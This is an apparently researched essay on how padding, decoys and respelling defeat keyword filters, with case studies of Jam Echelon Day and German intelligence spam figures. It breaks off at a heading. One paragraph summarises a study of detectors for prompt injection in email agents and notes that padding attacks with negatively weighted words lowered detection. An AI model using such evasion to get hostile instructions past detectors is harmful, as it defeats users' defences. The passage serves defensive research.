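# Keyword surveillance and adversarial noise: how padding and decoy text defeat filters that look for flagged words

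## How keyword filters score text and how added words defeat them

A keyword filter is a program that flags messages containing particular words, without interpreting what the messages say. Email providers use these filters to catch spam, parents to block web pages, online platforms to moderate content, and intelligence agencies to pick messages out of intercepted traffic. The search terms, addresses and phone numbers that an agency looks for are called selectors.

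Anyone who chooses the words in a text can interfere with a filter that works on words. A spammer can use padding, which means surrounding an advertisement with innocent text until the filter lets it through. A protester can write decoys, harmless messages full of suspicious words, to waste the time of the people who check the filter's output. Swamping occurs when false alarms become so numerous that nobody can find or review the real ones. Swamping can also happen by accident, as when ordinary spam set off the email search terms of Germany's foreign intelligence service. How vulnerable a filter is to padding or decoys depends mostly on how it calculates a score from the words.

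### From message to bag of words

Before the filter can compare a message with a list, it has to split the message into tokens, usually words or parts of words. Splitting at spaces and punctuation is mostly enough for English, but other languages take more work. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a 1.6-terabyte multilingual collection of text for training language models, used a statistical tokenizer for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A Vietnamese word can consist of two or three pieces separated by spaces, so the paper added every run of two or three neighbouring pieces to the tokens it checked.

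The filter then discards the order of the tokens and keeps a "bag of words", a record of which tokens occur and, in some filters, how often. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same bag. A threat and a newspaper report that quotes it produce bags that overlap heavily, and a filter that looks only for the threatening words cannot distinguish them. OpenWrt's *e2guardian filter group config file for version 3.1.2*, the settings file of a web filter, has an option for a list of forbidden searches, which stores each combination of words in alphabetical order. The filter blocks a listed combination in whatever order the user types the words. Some filters recover a little order by treating pairs of adjacent words as extra tokens, but each pair records only the order of those two words.

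### Three scoring rules

An any-match rule flags a message if it contains at least one listed term or combination of terms, regardless of what else the message contains. Alibaba Cloud's *LLM-Sensitive Keywords Filter*, a component for cleaning text data, uses this kind of rule to mark each text that contains a listed keyword, and by default it drops the marked texts.

A weighted score gives every known word a number, positive if the word suggests the thing the filter is looking for and negative if it suggests the opposite. The filter adds up the numbers and flags the message if the sum reaches a threshold. Write *w*ᵢ for the weight of word *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The score is then

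*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spam filters of this form with more than 250,000 features. People can set the weights by hand, or a program can learn them from examples. According to OpenWrt, the web filter's settings file uses positive values for phrases about bad subjects and negative values for phrases about good ones. OpenWrt suggests a limit of 50 for young children, 100 for older children and 160 for young adults. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, also adds up the scores of all the rules that apply to an email, as described in its *Adjusting Rule Scores*. Its manual calls the default threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider.

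An averaging rule accounts for a message's length by judging it on the share of its words that are on the list, or on the mean score of all its words. By default, the text-cleaning toolkit Data-Juicer passes a text if fewer than 4.5% of its words are on the list (*data_juicer.ops.filter*).

If the list contains *pills* and *casino*, the any-match rule flags the ten-word advertisement "Cheap pills and a free casino bonus for you today". It would still flag the advertisement with 90 or even 90,000 words about gardening added to the end.

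Two of the advertisement's ten words are listed, so its score under an averaging rule is 20%, above the 5% threshold. Adding ninety neutral words lowers the score to 2%, and the message passes. In general, a message with *k* listed words passes a threshold *t* once its total length exceeds *k*/*t*. Here that is 2/0.05 = 40 words, so adding 31 neutral words to the original ten is enough.

For the weighted score, suppose that each listed word has a weight of 2, so the advertisement scores 4, and that the threshold is 1. Adding neutral words, which have a weight of zero, leaves the score at 4. Good words, which are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, have negative weights and lower the score. If each has a weight of -0.5, six bring the score to 1, which still reaches the threshold, and a seventh brings it to 0.5. The spammer therefore needs seven added words, compared with 31 under the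 averaging rule, but all seven must be good words.

| Text | Any-match | Averaging, threshold 5% | Weighted score, threshold 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-word advertisement, two listed words | flagged | 20%, flagged | 4, flagged |
| The advertisement plus 90 neutral words | flagged | 2%, passes | 4, flagged |
| The advertisement plus seven good words | flagged | 12%, flagged | 0.5, passes |
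| Harmless 200-word letter, one listed word, the rest neutral | flagged | 0.5%, passes | 2, flagged |
| Harmless ten-word note, one listed word, the rest neutral | flagged | 10%, flagged | 2, flagged |

The last two rows are decoys. A single listed word triggers the any-match rule. Under the averaging rule, a 200-word letter needs ten listed words to reach the threshold, enough that it no longer looks much like a letter. Averaging doesn't protect against decoys in short texts, where one listed word makes up a large share of the text. Under a summing rule, longer texts tend to score higher because they have more words to add up. OpenWrt's file therefore advises a lower limit for search queries, which are only a few words long, than for whole pages.

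### Why resistance to padding invites decoys

The conflict extends beyond these three rules. If a filter flags a short text and no added words can change that result, it must also flag every longer text that contains the short one, including a court judgment that quotes it. If the filter instead passes the judgment because of the words around the quotation, a spammer can use those same words as padding. A filter that uses only a bag of words cannot distinguish the judge's text from the spammer's, because both can have the same word counts.

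An any-match rule can remove harmless text even when nobody is writing decoys, as happened with C4, a large collection of English web text for training language models. To remove offensive language, its makers dropped every document that contained a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted a random sample of 100,000 dropped documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% were rightly dropped, since the blocklist was also meant to catch hateful and toxic text, but many were clearly mistakes. The rule also removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

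*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* used an averaging rule for a similar job, discarding documents whose share of flagged words was too high. This removed about 1% of the documents in each language. It isn't a clean comparison of the two rules, because the word lists were also kept narrow. Native speakers were told to keep only words that people systematically use in a sexual context, and to remove insults and any word with medical, scientific or everyday uses. A narrow list reduces false alarms under any rule, but it also misses unwanted text that uses other words.

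When a filter adds up word weights, appended words can lower a message's score only if they have negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained ordinary spam filters on two public email collections, from 2006 and 2007, and assumed an attacker who knew every weight. Appending seven good words, those the filter associated with legitimate mail, got every spam message past the 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 one. The researchers then retrained both filters so that no weight could fall below zero. Good words ended up with a weight of exactly zero, and the attack stopped working because nothing a spammer appended could lower the score.

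The constraint reduced accuracy on ordinary mail, with no attacker present, from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one. The 2006 filter missed 18% of spam, up from less than 1%. A drop is to be expected, because good words are evidence that a message is legitimate and the constrained filter has to ignore them. Fleshman and colleagues argue that the tradeoff suits malware detection, partly because people who write harmless programs don't want them flagged. People who write decoys do, and the constraint makes decoys more effective, since no amount of innocent text in a message can offset a suspicious word.

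Gains against padding do not always add the same number of false alarms. A weighted score can do badly on both counts, and better training can improve one with little harm to the other. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built a linear detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in an email to hijack the AI assistant that processes it. Repeating the words with the most negative weights, such as *please* and *minutes*, reduced the share of attacks that the detector caught, but padding the attacks with random harmless emails did not. A simpler text classifier from the same study wrongly flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts in a collection that other researchers had designed around trigger words.

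Hashmi and colleagues tried two remedies for those false alarms. They adjusted the threshold until only about 5% of the harmless texts set off the alarm, but one detector then caught just 36.9% of the attacks in a separate benchmark. Adding the harmless texts to the training data worked far better. False alarms on that collection fell to 0.6%, while the F1 score on the same attack benchmark fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. However, the training and test texts came from the same collection, and someone who writes decoys on purpose can use words that the training data did not cover.

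The argument about the court judgment also assumes that the filter scores the text as a whole. A filter can instead score each passage separately and judge the message by its worst one. Padding elsewhere in the message then has no effect, but one bad passage is enough to get a long, harmless document flagged. This is the any-match problem again, with passages instead of single words. Only a filter that uses word order and meaning might avoid it, because such a filter has some way to tell a quotation from a threat.

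### False alarms and the cost of review

A false positive is a harmless message that the filter flags, and a false negative is a message of interest that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly of interest:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are of interest. Suppose that 100 messages in a million matter, a base rate of 0.01%. The filter catches 90 of them, leaving 10 false negatives, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even that low error rate produces about 1,000 false positives, because it applies to 999,900 messages. Precision is therefore 90/(90 + 1,000), or about 8%.

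Catching all 100 messages would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about computer break-ins, using an imaginary network that has one security officer, logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks a day. If each attack leaves ten records, even a detector that misses nothing must raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that the officer would have learned to ignore them by then.

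If 10,000 decoys are added to the million messages and the filter flags all of the decoys, precision drops to 90/(90 + 1,000 + 10,000), or about 0.8%. The filter still catches the same 90 messages, so its recall is unchanged. The practical effect of the decoys depends on what happens to a message after the filter flags it.

If a person has to review each alarm and each review takes a minute, the original 1,090 alarms take about 18 hours and the new total of 11,090 takes about 185. An agency that can pay for 185 hours of work still finds all 90 messages. One that has staff for only 1,090 reviews and picks alarms at random will find about nine. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that, for the operator, responding to every alarm is expensive when real cases are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

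Decoys take up less of reviewers' time under some conditions. If the decoys are near-copies of one another or come from a few known senders, a reviewer can discard them in bulk. If the filter ranks messages by score, decoys that score lower than the messages it is meant to find appear last. A filter that deletes or blocks messages automatically has no reviewers to exhaust, and its false positives harm whoever wrote or wanted the harmless messages.

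### Respelling

A third way to defeat a keyword filter is to disguise the flagged word and leave the rest of the message unchanged, for example by respelling *casino* as *cas1no*. With the list from the earlier example, padding would instead add a paragraph about tomatoes after the casino advertisement, and a decoy would be "The casino scene is the best part of the film." Spam filter researchers usually treat these methods separately. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls padding "good word insertion" and respelling "bad word obfuscation."

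The difference matters because respelling can defeat filters that padding can't. A filter that splits text into whole words treats *cas1no* as an unknown token. If both listed words in the advertisement are respelled this way, the any-match rule finds nothing, the flagged share is zero, and the weighted score drops from 4 to 0. The two methods also require different defences, since a program that turns digits back into letters can undo *cas1no* but doesn't remove the added text about tomatoes.

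Whether altering words or adding them does more damage seems to depend on the filter, and the published tests disagree. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), a review of the spam literature, describes an experiment in which obfuscated words had limited effect while added words cut accuracy severely. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) found that the more damaging attack differed between hate speech detectors. Against a neural network that used whole words as tokens, replacing letters with digits cut the F1 score for hate speech from 0.76 to 0.09, while appending 10 to 50 common English words cut it only to 0.64. Against a detector that used runs of one to five characters, replacing letters with digits cut F1 from 0.75 to 0.61, while adding words cut it to 0.48. A respelled word keeps many of its short character runs, so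 the character-based detector could still recognise parts of it.

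## Jam Echelon Day, 1999: flooding a surveillance system with trigger words

In October 1999, activists asked internet users around the world to fill their emails with words such as *bomb* and *revolution* on a single day. They wanted to swamp Echelon, a system the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used to intercept international communications. Nobody outside the agencies that ran Echelon knows whether Jam Echelon Day had any effect on them. But the US National Security Agency (NSA), the leading partner in Echelon, had published some research on sorting text that gives some idea of how such emails would have fared.

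### What was known about Echelon

Most public knowledge of Echelon came from journalists and from two reports to the European Parliament. The first was Wright's *An appraisal of technologies of political control* (1998). In *EU*, the civil liberties group Statewatch summarised the report's account of listening bases that searched intercepted traffic using "Dictionaries" of keywords, phrases and people's names. *Remembering Jam Echelon Day 2001/1999* reproduces the report's claim that the NSA routinely intercepted all email, telephone and fax communications within Europe.

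The second report, *Development of surveillance technology and risk of abuse of economic information* (1999), by the journalist Duncan Campbell, was more detailed and in places more cautious. Campbell found no evidence that the agencies could search telephone calls for spoken keywords, although the earlier report had suggested it. Until the 1970s, he wrote, NSA analysts compared intercepted messages by hand with "watch lists" of names and topics. Echelon automated this job with a "Dictionary" computer at each station, which stored names, topics, addresses, telephone numbers and other criteria, and forwarded matching messages to the agency that had requested them. Campbell compared this to a web search engine, where the user can combine terms and specify how they relate. A Dictionary therefore used keywords, but many of its entries were selectors such as phone numbers, or combinations of terms.

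Campbell relied on US military documents, former employees and earlier press investigations. A committee of the European Parliament later investigated the same subject. Its rapporteur, Gerhard Schmid (2001), published the *Report on the existence of a global system* that July. The committee had no formal proof but considered the system's existence "no longer in doubt", according to the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001). Committee member Jan Marinus Wiersma told Radio Netherlands that the agencies used keywords "with a kind of search engine", the World Socialist Web Site (2001) reported. The committee also thought only a small number of messages reached an intelligence officer.

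Wallace (2000) noted in *Digital Spies Are Watching You* that only a handful of the Dictionaries' keywords had ever appeared in print, and that nobody knew what happened to an innocent email that matched.

One public indication of how much work the filters left for people comes from William Studeman, a former NSA director, who described an unnamed collection system in 1992. Campbell used Studeman's figures to illustrate systems like Echelon, and the online newsletter lambda (1999) reprinted them. The system took in a million items every half hour. Filters discarded all but 6,500, and 1,000 of those met the criteria for forwarding. Analysts normally selected ten, which led to one report. At that rate the system forwarded 48,000 items a day, and analysts rejected 99% of them. Protesters could have doubled the analysts' load with another 48,000 messages a day if every one met the forwarding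 criteria. A worldwide campaign could plausibly have sent that many, so the protest's prospects depended mostly on whether its emails would meet the criteria.

### The call for fifty keywords

Robert Kemp, an activist from Michigan, proposed the protest on a mailing list for "hacktivists", people who use computers for political protest. On 29 September 1999, mea culpa (1999), a member of a computer security list, passed on his call in *Global JAM ECHELON Day*. Kemp asked everyone to send at least one email containing at least 50 keywords on 21 October. He chose that date because a day of protest against police brutality was planned for the next day, and he hoped Echelon would be too busy to scrutinise emails about those demonstrations. Kemp said in an interview for *Spy in the sky?* (Balint, 1999) that supporters had translated the call into French, German and Russian.

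A dispute over credit began before the day itself. Wired News attributed the idea to the American Justice Federation, a group linked to the militia movement, and gave the date as 18 October. Hack Story's *Jam Echelon Day* preserves the emails that followed. Kemp's side accused the federation of sabotage. Its chairwoman, Linda Thompson, replied that she had repeatedly told the reporter her group had nothing to do with the date. She did circulate her own keyword list, full of terms from American militia politics such as *Waco*, *Ruby Ridge* and *Whitewater*.

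Kemp admitted that he did not know which words Echelon used, but thought it "safe to assume" that *revolution*, *manifesto* and *revolt* would work. He also told participants that they needn't write proper sentences, because the computers only looked for certain words. Campbell's report supports the general idea of word matching, but not the assumption that one common political word was enough to flag a message. A filter that flagged every message containing *revolution* would have caught history essays, music reviews and advertisements every day, and would have overwhelmed the agencies long before the protest.

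Many of the emails may also never have reached a Dictionary. According to Campbell, a former employee said that the NSA had installed collection software at nine internet exchanges by 1995. But US law normally required the agency to discard messages that neither began nor ended abroad, which should have excluded emails between people in the US. David Casacuberta, a Spanish internet rights campaigner quoted in lambda, called sending the keywords from Barcelona to Madrid "a childish exercise" because no American would be listening. He was probably overstating this, since Campbell pointed out that even short-distance European traffic could travel through exchanges in California. Casacuberta also objected, more convincingly, that a Corsican separatist or a Spanish drug dealer would not write to colleagues in English.

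People had been baiting the NSA as a private joke long before Jam Echelon Day made it a coordinated event. In an email that Hack Story reproduces, the critic t byfield recalled that people had been adding "spook fodder" to their messages for close to a decade. Tim May, a founder of the Cypherpunks mailing list on cryptography and privacy, had kept a block of such words in his email signature for at least seven years. The text editor Emacs has a command, *spook*, that inserts a random selection of suspicious words into an outgoing message.

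### No measured disruption

There is no usable estimate of how many people took part. Organisers hoped for millions of emails, but the Los Angeles Times, in *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful*, reported that it was impossible to count them. The NSA declined to comment.

Outside experts expected the protest to have no effect. Wayne Madsen of the Electronic Privacy Information Center predicted "a lot of laughter" at the NSA. Campbell said that the agency was used to screening out noise from enemies, and that this was merely "noise from dissenting citizens". Simon Davies of Privacy International was more careful, and doubted that anyone would ever know whether the protest had worked. Madsen and Campbell were making informed guesses without access to the system. Later evidence that ordinary junk mail burdened intelligence agencies suggests that the agencies' filters removed noise less well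 than Campbell supposed.

Activists repeated the protest on 21 October 2001, this time through the website Cipherwar. Their press release, which LinuxSecurity published as *Participate in Global Internet Activism on Jam Echelon Day, October 21st* (2001), offered a list of 1,700 trigger words. There is no measurement of that event either.

### Decoys that a computer cannot recognise

The best technical criticism came in January 1999, nine months before the first protest. Someone had proposed flooding Echelon with "annoyance messages", and an anonymous member of the Cypherpunks list replied in *Suggestion for Public Echelon counter-measures* (1999) that flagged keywords and volume were not enough. The member argued that computers also had to be unable to feasibly distinguish the decoys from messages of real interest, or the agencies would change Echelon to ignore them. The member doubted that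 even a "fancy cutting-edge AI-based scheme" could write such messages, and thought it absurd to expect millions of volunteers.

Jam Echelon Day fell far short of this standard. The organisers announced the date, published sample keywords and told people not to bother with sentences. In a statement that day, printed in lambda, Campbell said the NSA could recognise an advertised string of keywords as noise and not process it. A fairly simple program could do this by looking for the published lists, or for any email with dozens of trigger words and little else.

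The campaign's website did have a program that wrote fuller decoys. *Today, Oct 21, 1999 is "Jam Echelon Day"* (Farber, 1999) includes a sample, a mock presidential memorandum about defectors and smuggled plutonium. The memo is written in sentences, but it uses the same phrase about everybody sitting down for Christmas dinner twice in one short paragraph. Anyone who collected a few of these memos could have listed the stock phrases and filtered for them. ScareMail, a later program, also generates text to surround the trigger words.

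If the NSA had discarded every email that contained a published list of trigger words, someone with a real secret could have pasted the list under a message as padding to get it discarded too. The agency could have reduced this risk by keeping any email that matched a suspect's address or phone number, whatever words it contained.

### Comparing texts by runs of letters

Some critics thought the protest would fail because, as The Register concluded in *Scheme to crash US Echelon net snoop ops hatched*, the NSA "appears not to track keywords at all". The article's evidence was an NSA fact sheet, *Information Sorting and Retrieval by Language or Topic* (2009), first released in 1993, which describes a method that uses no keywords, dictionaries or grammar. The Cypherpunks were already discussing the same technology in *NSA's text search algorithm* (1994). But a fact sheet offering a technology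 to businesses shows only that the NSA had the method. Campbell, who described it in his report, still called keyword recognition "fundamental" to the Dictionary computers and treated topic analysis as their likely successor.

Campbell illustrated the weakness of keywords with an example from a standard US test, a search for documents about subsidies to Airbus. Searching for *Airbus* and *subsidies* finds an article about export subsidies for goods that were shipped on an Airbus, but misses a financial analysis of a company in the consortium that never names the aircraft.

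With the NSA's method, the user supplies example documents instead of keywords, and a program looks for texts that resemble them. It compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive characters. The word *carpet*, for instance, contains the 3-grams *car*, *arp*, *rpe* and *pet*. Damashek, in *Gauging Similarity with n-Grams* (1995), used runs of five characters for English. The agency's patent, *Method of retrieving documents that concern the same topic*, sets out the steps:

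1. Count every n-gram in the text, moving along one character at a time.
2. Divide each count by the total, so that long and short texts are comparable.
3. Subtract the average share that each n-gram has across the whole collection. This removes most of the effect of common phrases such as "is the".
4. Compare the remaining numbers with those of the example document.

If *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the shares of n-gram *j* in the two texts, and *μ*ⱼ is its average share in the collection, the similarity score is

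*S* = Σ(*x*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ) / √[Σ(*x*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)² × Σ(*y*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)²]

Two texts with identical proportions score 1, and texts with nothing distinctive in common score around 0. The user sets the score above which a text counts as a match.

Damashek tested the method on more than a million English documents at a public competition for search systems. With only a brief description of what to find, it beat the median of 34 systems on two of 50 queries. With full example documents, it did at least as well as half the systems on 18 of 50. Damashek considered this comparable to some of the best systems. That seems generous, since the method was below the median on the other 32 queries. Its real advantages were that it worked unchanged in about two dozen languages and tolerated garbled text. Damashek reported that it had been in practical government use for several years.

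A list of 50 trigger words on many subjects would probably have scored low. A simplified calculation treats whole words as the units and ignores the subtraction of averages. If the example document has 50 distinctive words, all equally frequent, and the list shares three of them, the similarity is 3/50, or 0.06. A message that shared 25 would score 0.5. Kemp's advice to sound as subversive as possible on every subject at once would have kept the score low for any one subject.

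A list that stuck to one subject could have worked better. Thompson's keywords were mostly about militias and federal agencies, so they might have resembled an example document about militias. The method doesn't check whether a text consists of sentences, and shuffling the words doesn't change the n-grams inside each word. For the same reason, an analyst could also have given the program one protest email as the example and used it to find the others, even if their senders had rearranged the list.

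Trigger words in a signature would have had much less effect. Because the method works with proportions, ten suspicious words below a long letter about a holiday barely change the result. This makes it as vulnerable to padding as an averaging rule.

### Semantic Forests

The NSA's other published method could name a topic that the text never mentioned. In August 1999, two months before the protest, the agency received a patent for it, *Automatically generating a topic description for text and searching and sorting text* (Nelson, Schone and Bates, 1999). The method closely resembles Semantic Forests, software that Schone and other NSA researchers had described in NIST's *Proceedings* (1997). Semantic Forests grew out of earlier work by Schone and Nelson on labelling the topics of text and transcribed speech.

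The program reduces each word to its root and scores it. Words score higher if they are rare in the language, occur often in the text or belong to a part of speech that tends to indicate the topic. Proper nouns can count double, while articles score zero. The program then looks up each word in a dictionary and passes part of its score to the words in the definition. It can look those words up too, building a tree under each word of the original text. It then combines the trees, favouring words that appear in several of them. The highest-scoring words, perhaps 20, describe the topic.

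Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a text of two words, *dog* and *wolf*. Both definitions contain *canine*, which receives 0.97 points from *dog* and 0.90 from *wolf*. Because both trees lead to *canine*, the final formula raises its score to 9.65, above *dog* at 5.22 and *wolf* at 5.21. The program can therefore match a text about dogs with one about wolves even if they share no important words.

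The example is a bare list of words, and the program handles it easily. It would presumably have done the same with *bomb*, *C4* and *AK47*, and reported that the email was about weapons. Thompson's list was full of proper names, which the scoring favours. Semantic Forests goes well beyond a word list because it recognises related vocabulary, but it still starts from a bag of words. The NSA Speech Group's *System Description* of its 1997 competition entry lists word-sense disambiguation among the features the system lacked, so it had no separate step to tell a bomb in a terrorist plot from a film that bombed at the box office.

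The published research therefore only partly supports the critics. The n-gram method would probably have ignored most mixed lists, while Semantic Forests might have accepted a list with a consistent theme. Both could have flagged a thriller or a newspaper report as a message of interest, since they identify a text's topic, not its author's intent. The Cypherpunks objection is stronger than The Register's because it doesn't depend on which method the NSA used. Thousands of people sent similar lists on an announced date, which made the lists easy for the agency to recognise.

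### A protest as a signal

Many of the organisers did not expect to jam Echelon. Their 1999 website, which Farber quoted, called that goal "lofty and likely unattainable" and asked whether it wasn't better to signal displeasure than to passively accept surveillance. It also linked to encryption software. In *Jam Echelon day is today, definitely not a publicity stunt* (2001), the journalist Declan McCullagh published an email from Michael Teetering, one of that year's organisers, who conceded that "publicity stunt" might be a fair description and saw nothing wrong with that.

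The protest had some success as publicity. Newspapers in the United States covered it, and some of their readers learned about Echelon for the first time. Campbell welcomed the day for this reason, though he expected it to have no effect on the NSA. Glyn Ford, a British member of the European Parliament who sat on the panel that published the two reports, welcomed it for the same reason.

However, Kemp's original call had promised more than publicity. He told participants that they could "at least temporarily jam" the system, and he wanted demonstrators to benefit from the confusion. Byfield objected that the campaign misled tens of thousands of people into thinking they were making a difference and gave them a false sense of security. Anyone who planned a demonstration by email that week, assuming Echelon was overloaded, would have been relying on an effect that nobody had shown. Tech Monitor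 asked why people didn't simply use encryption. The anonymous Cypherpunk had also suggested encryption in January, as a way to take real messages out of the agencies' intercepts instead of adding false alarms to them.

It is harder to credit the protest with political results. Lambda reported that in November 1999 US lawmakers approved a provision requiring the NSA to explain its legal standards for interception, but the sponsor, Representative Bob Barr, had been calling for hearings on Echelon since earlier that year. In September 2001 the European Parliament voted 367 to 154 for a resolution urging stronger protection of private correspondence, after an inquiry that followed several years of reports and press coverage.

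## Spam in German and American intelligence collection, 2009 to 2026

There is better evidence about unplanned floods of messages than about Jam Echelon Day. In 2010 the search terms of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), matched more than 37 million communications, of which its staff judged 213 relevant. The members of parliament who oversee the service attributed much of the increase since 2009 to spam. In 2011, spam from a single hacked email account caused a surge in the NSA's collection.

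### How the BND searches international traffic

German law allows the BND to search communications between Germany and other countries for signs of certain dangers, such as terrorism, without first suspecting anyone in particular. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024) sets out the procedure. The BND applies to the Interior Ministry, listing its search terms, the region it is interested in and the cables or satellite links it wants to tap. An order lasts at most three months and may cover no more than 20% of the capacity of those routes. The G 10 Commission, an independent body that reviews this kind of surveillance for parliament, must also agree. The search then has six steps:

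1. **Collection.** Cable operators divert a copy of the traffic to the BND, which intercepts satellite and radio links itself. The traffic arrives in bundles, with tens of thousands of transmissions sharing one route.
2. **Sorting.** Software separates the data by type, for example video streams, browsing data and telecommunications.
3. **Removal of domestic traffic.** A filter looks for signs that everyone involved is German or in Germany, such as the dialling code +49, web domains ending in .de, and numbers and addresses on a list that the BND keeps. The government estimates that this and a further check of metadata remove 96% to 98% of domestic communications.
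4. **Matching.** Software compares what is left with the approved search terms and immediately deletes everything that does not match.
5. **Manual review.** Staff examine the matches in several stages. They delete whatever is irrelevant, along with any domestic or intimate communications that the software missed.
6. **Later checks.** At least every six months, staff review whether the BND still needs the personal data it kept.

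As the court describes it, matching appears to select any message that contains a search term, so padding would not keep such a message out of review.

The search terms are secret, but the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services, describes two kinds in its report for 2021, *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2024). "Formal" terms are phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, while content terms are words, such as the names of military goods. The law forbids terms that would single out a phone line or account in Germany, or one that a German uses abroad. The BND can search for a foreigner's address in another country, but it needs words to find people it does not yet know about.

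### The 2010 figures

The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2012) gives the figures for 2010. Its 2010 report of the same title covers 2009 and also gives numbers for 2008. "Proliferation" covers the spread of weapons and illegal trade in related goods and technology, and "smuggling" means the smuggling of people.

| Year and area | Matches | Relevant | Matches per relevant item |
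| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008, terrorism | 349,855 | 9 | 38,900 |
| 2008, proliferation | 1,861,935 | 385 | 4,800 |
| 2009, terrorism | 1,807,580 | 69 | 26,200 |
| 2009, proliferation | 5,034,145 | 209 | 24,100 |
| 2010, terrorism | 10,213,329 | 29 | 352,000 |
| 2010, proliferation | 27,079,533 | 180 | 150,000 |
| 2010, smuggling | 45,655 | 4 | 11,400 |

In 2010 the three areas together produced 37,338,517 matches, of which 213 were relevant, or about one in 175,000. The year before, the BND had 6,841,725 matches, of which 278 were relevant, or about one in 25,000. Matches rose more than fivefold while the number of relevant items fell by almost a quarter.

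The BND used 1,944 terms for terrorism in the first half of 2010 and 1,808 in the second. For proliferation it used 12,843 and then 13,304, and for smuggling 313 and then 321. Terrorism terms produced an average of about 5,400 matches each over the year, compared with 2,100 for proliferation terms and 144 for smuggling terms. A few everyday words may have produced most of the matches, and thousands of phone numbers and product names almost none.

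Email was by far the least productive source. In the terrorism area, 10,208,525 of the matches were emails, but none of the 29 relevant items was listed as an email. The panel counted 17 items from web forums, seven items of metadata and five voice calls. If all 29 came from the 4,804 matches that were not emails, about one in 166 of those matches was relevant. The contrast was greater in the smuggling area, where none of the 45,599 emails was relevant but four of the 56 other matches were, all of them voice calls. The proliferation area did yield 12 relevant emails, along with 94 faxes and 74 voice calls.

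Spammers send emails by the million at almost no cost, while junk faxes and phone calls cost more and are less common. That probably explains some of the gap, but people with something to hide may also have been more careful with email, for example by encrypting it.

How much work the spam caused is less clear. The BND received about 102,000 matches a day, roughly twice the 48,000 a day that William Studeman's figures imply for an American system in 1992. At one minute per match, reviewing a year's matches would have taken about 622,000 hours, or a year's work for around 370 people. The BND probably discarded much of the spam in bulk or by machine, but the panel did not explain how.

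The figures also don't establish that spam buried messages the BND would otherwise have found. Relevant items on terrorism fell from 69 to 29, but relevant items from web forums fell from 58 to 17, enough to account for the whole drop. Email had contributed only one relevant item on terrorism in 2008 and one in 2009, when there were far fewer matches to review. Reviewers who were busy with spam may have had less time for the forums, or the forums may have had less of interest that year.

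### Spam, more capacity or vaguer words

The panel gave spam as a reason for the increase, citing general estimates that spam made up about 90% of international email. It argued that the BND could not do without content terms, which could include common words and words connected with current events. Many spam emails contained the same words, so the panel considered a fairly high share of spam among the matches unavoidable. It said the volume had grown sharply in the first half of 2010 because of spam and then gradually declined. The panel had already cited spam as a cause of the smaller rise in 2009.

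The panel did not say why spammers used such words. Some may have written about the news to attract readers. Others may have pasted in news text as padding to get past spam filters, in which case the padding was triggering surveillance filters.

A lawyer who often emailed clients and colleagues abroad sued over the 2010 searches and rejected the panel's explanation. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Rechtsschutz gegen Anordnung einer strategischen Beschränkung des Telekommunikationsverkehrs durch den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2014), the lawyer argued that neither the number of search terms nor the amount of spam had grown enough to account for the jump, so the BND must have expanded its technical capacity, chosen especially common and unspecific terms, or both. The lawyer considered the searches disproportionate, since 37 million matches had led to only 12 relevant emails.

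The panel is plausibly right that most of the matches were spam, and the lawyer could also be right about why matches rose so much. If spam caused the entire increase over 2009, it made up at least 82% of the 2010 matches, which is compatible with its 90% share of all email. But that high share does not by itself explain why matches rose more than fivefold in one year, because there was plenty of spam in 2009 too. If the BND had tapped more cables or added words that were more common, most of the extra matches would also have been spam, because most email was.

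The spammers may also have changed their wording, which is a third possibility. One large spam campaign built around a news story could have set off the same search term millions of times. The panel described a surge followed by a gradual decline, which fits this explanation somewhat better than it fits a permanent increase in capacity. However, the panel did not publish the number of matches for each half of the year, so outsiders can't check the pattern.

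Spam also can't fully explain the low yield unless it made up well over 90% of the matches. Removing nine tenths of the matches would have left about 3.7 million, and only one in 17,500 of those would have been relevant. Relevant messages were probably very rare, as they are in most searches of this kind, and a topical word is weak evidence that a message matters. The search may still have been worthwhile, since a single message about a planned attack could justify a great deal of sorting. The panel's report gives no information about what the 213 relevant items contained or what the BND did with them.

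### Why the courts left the question open

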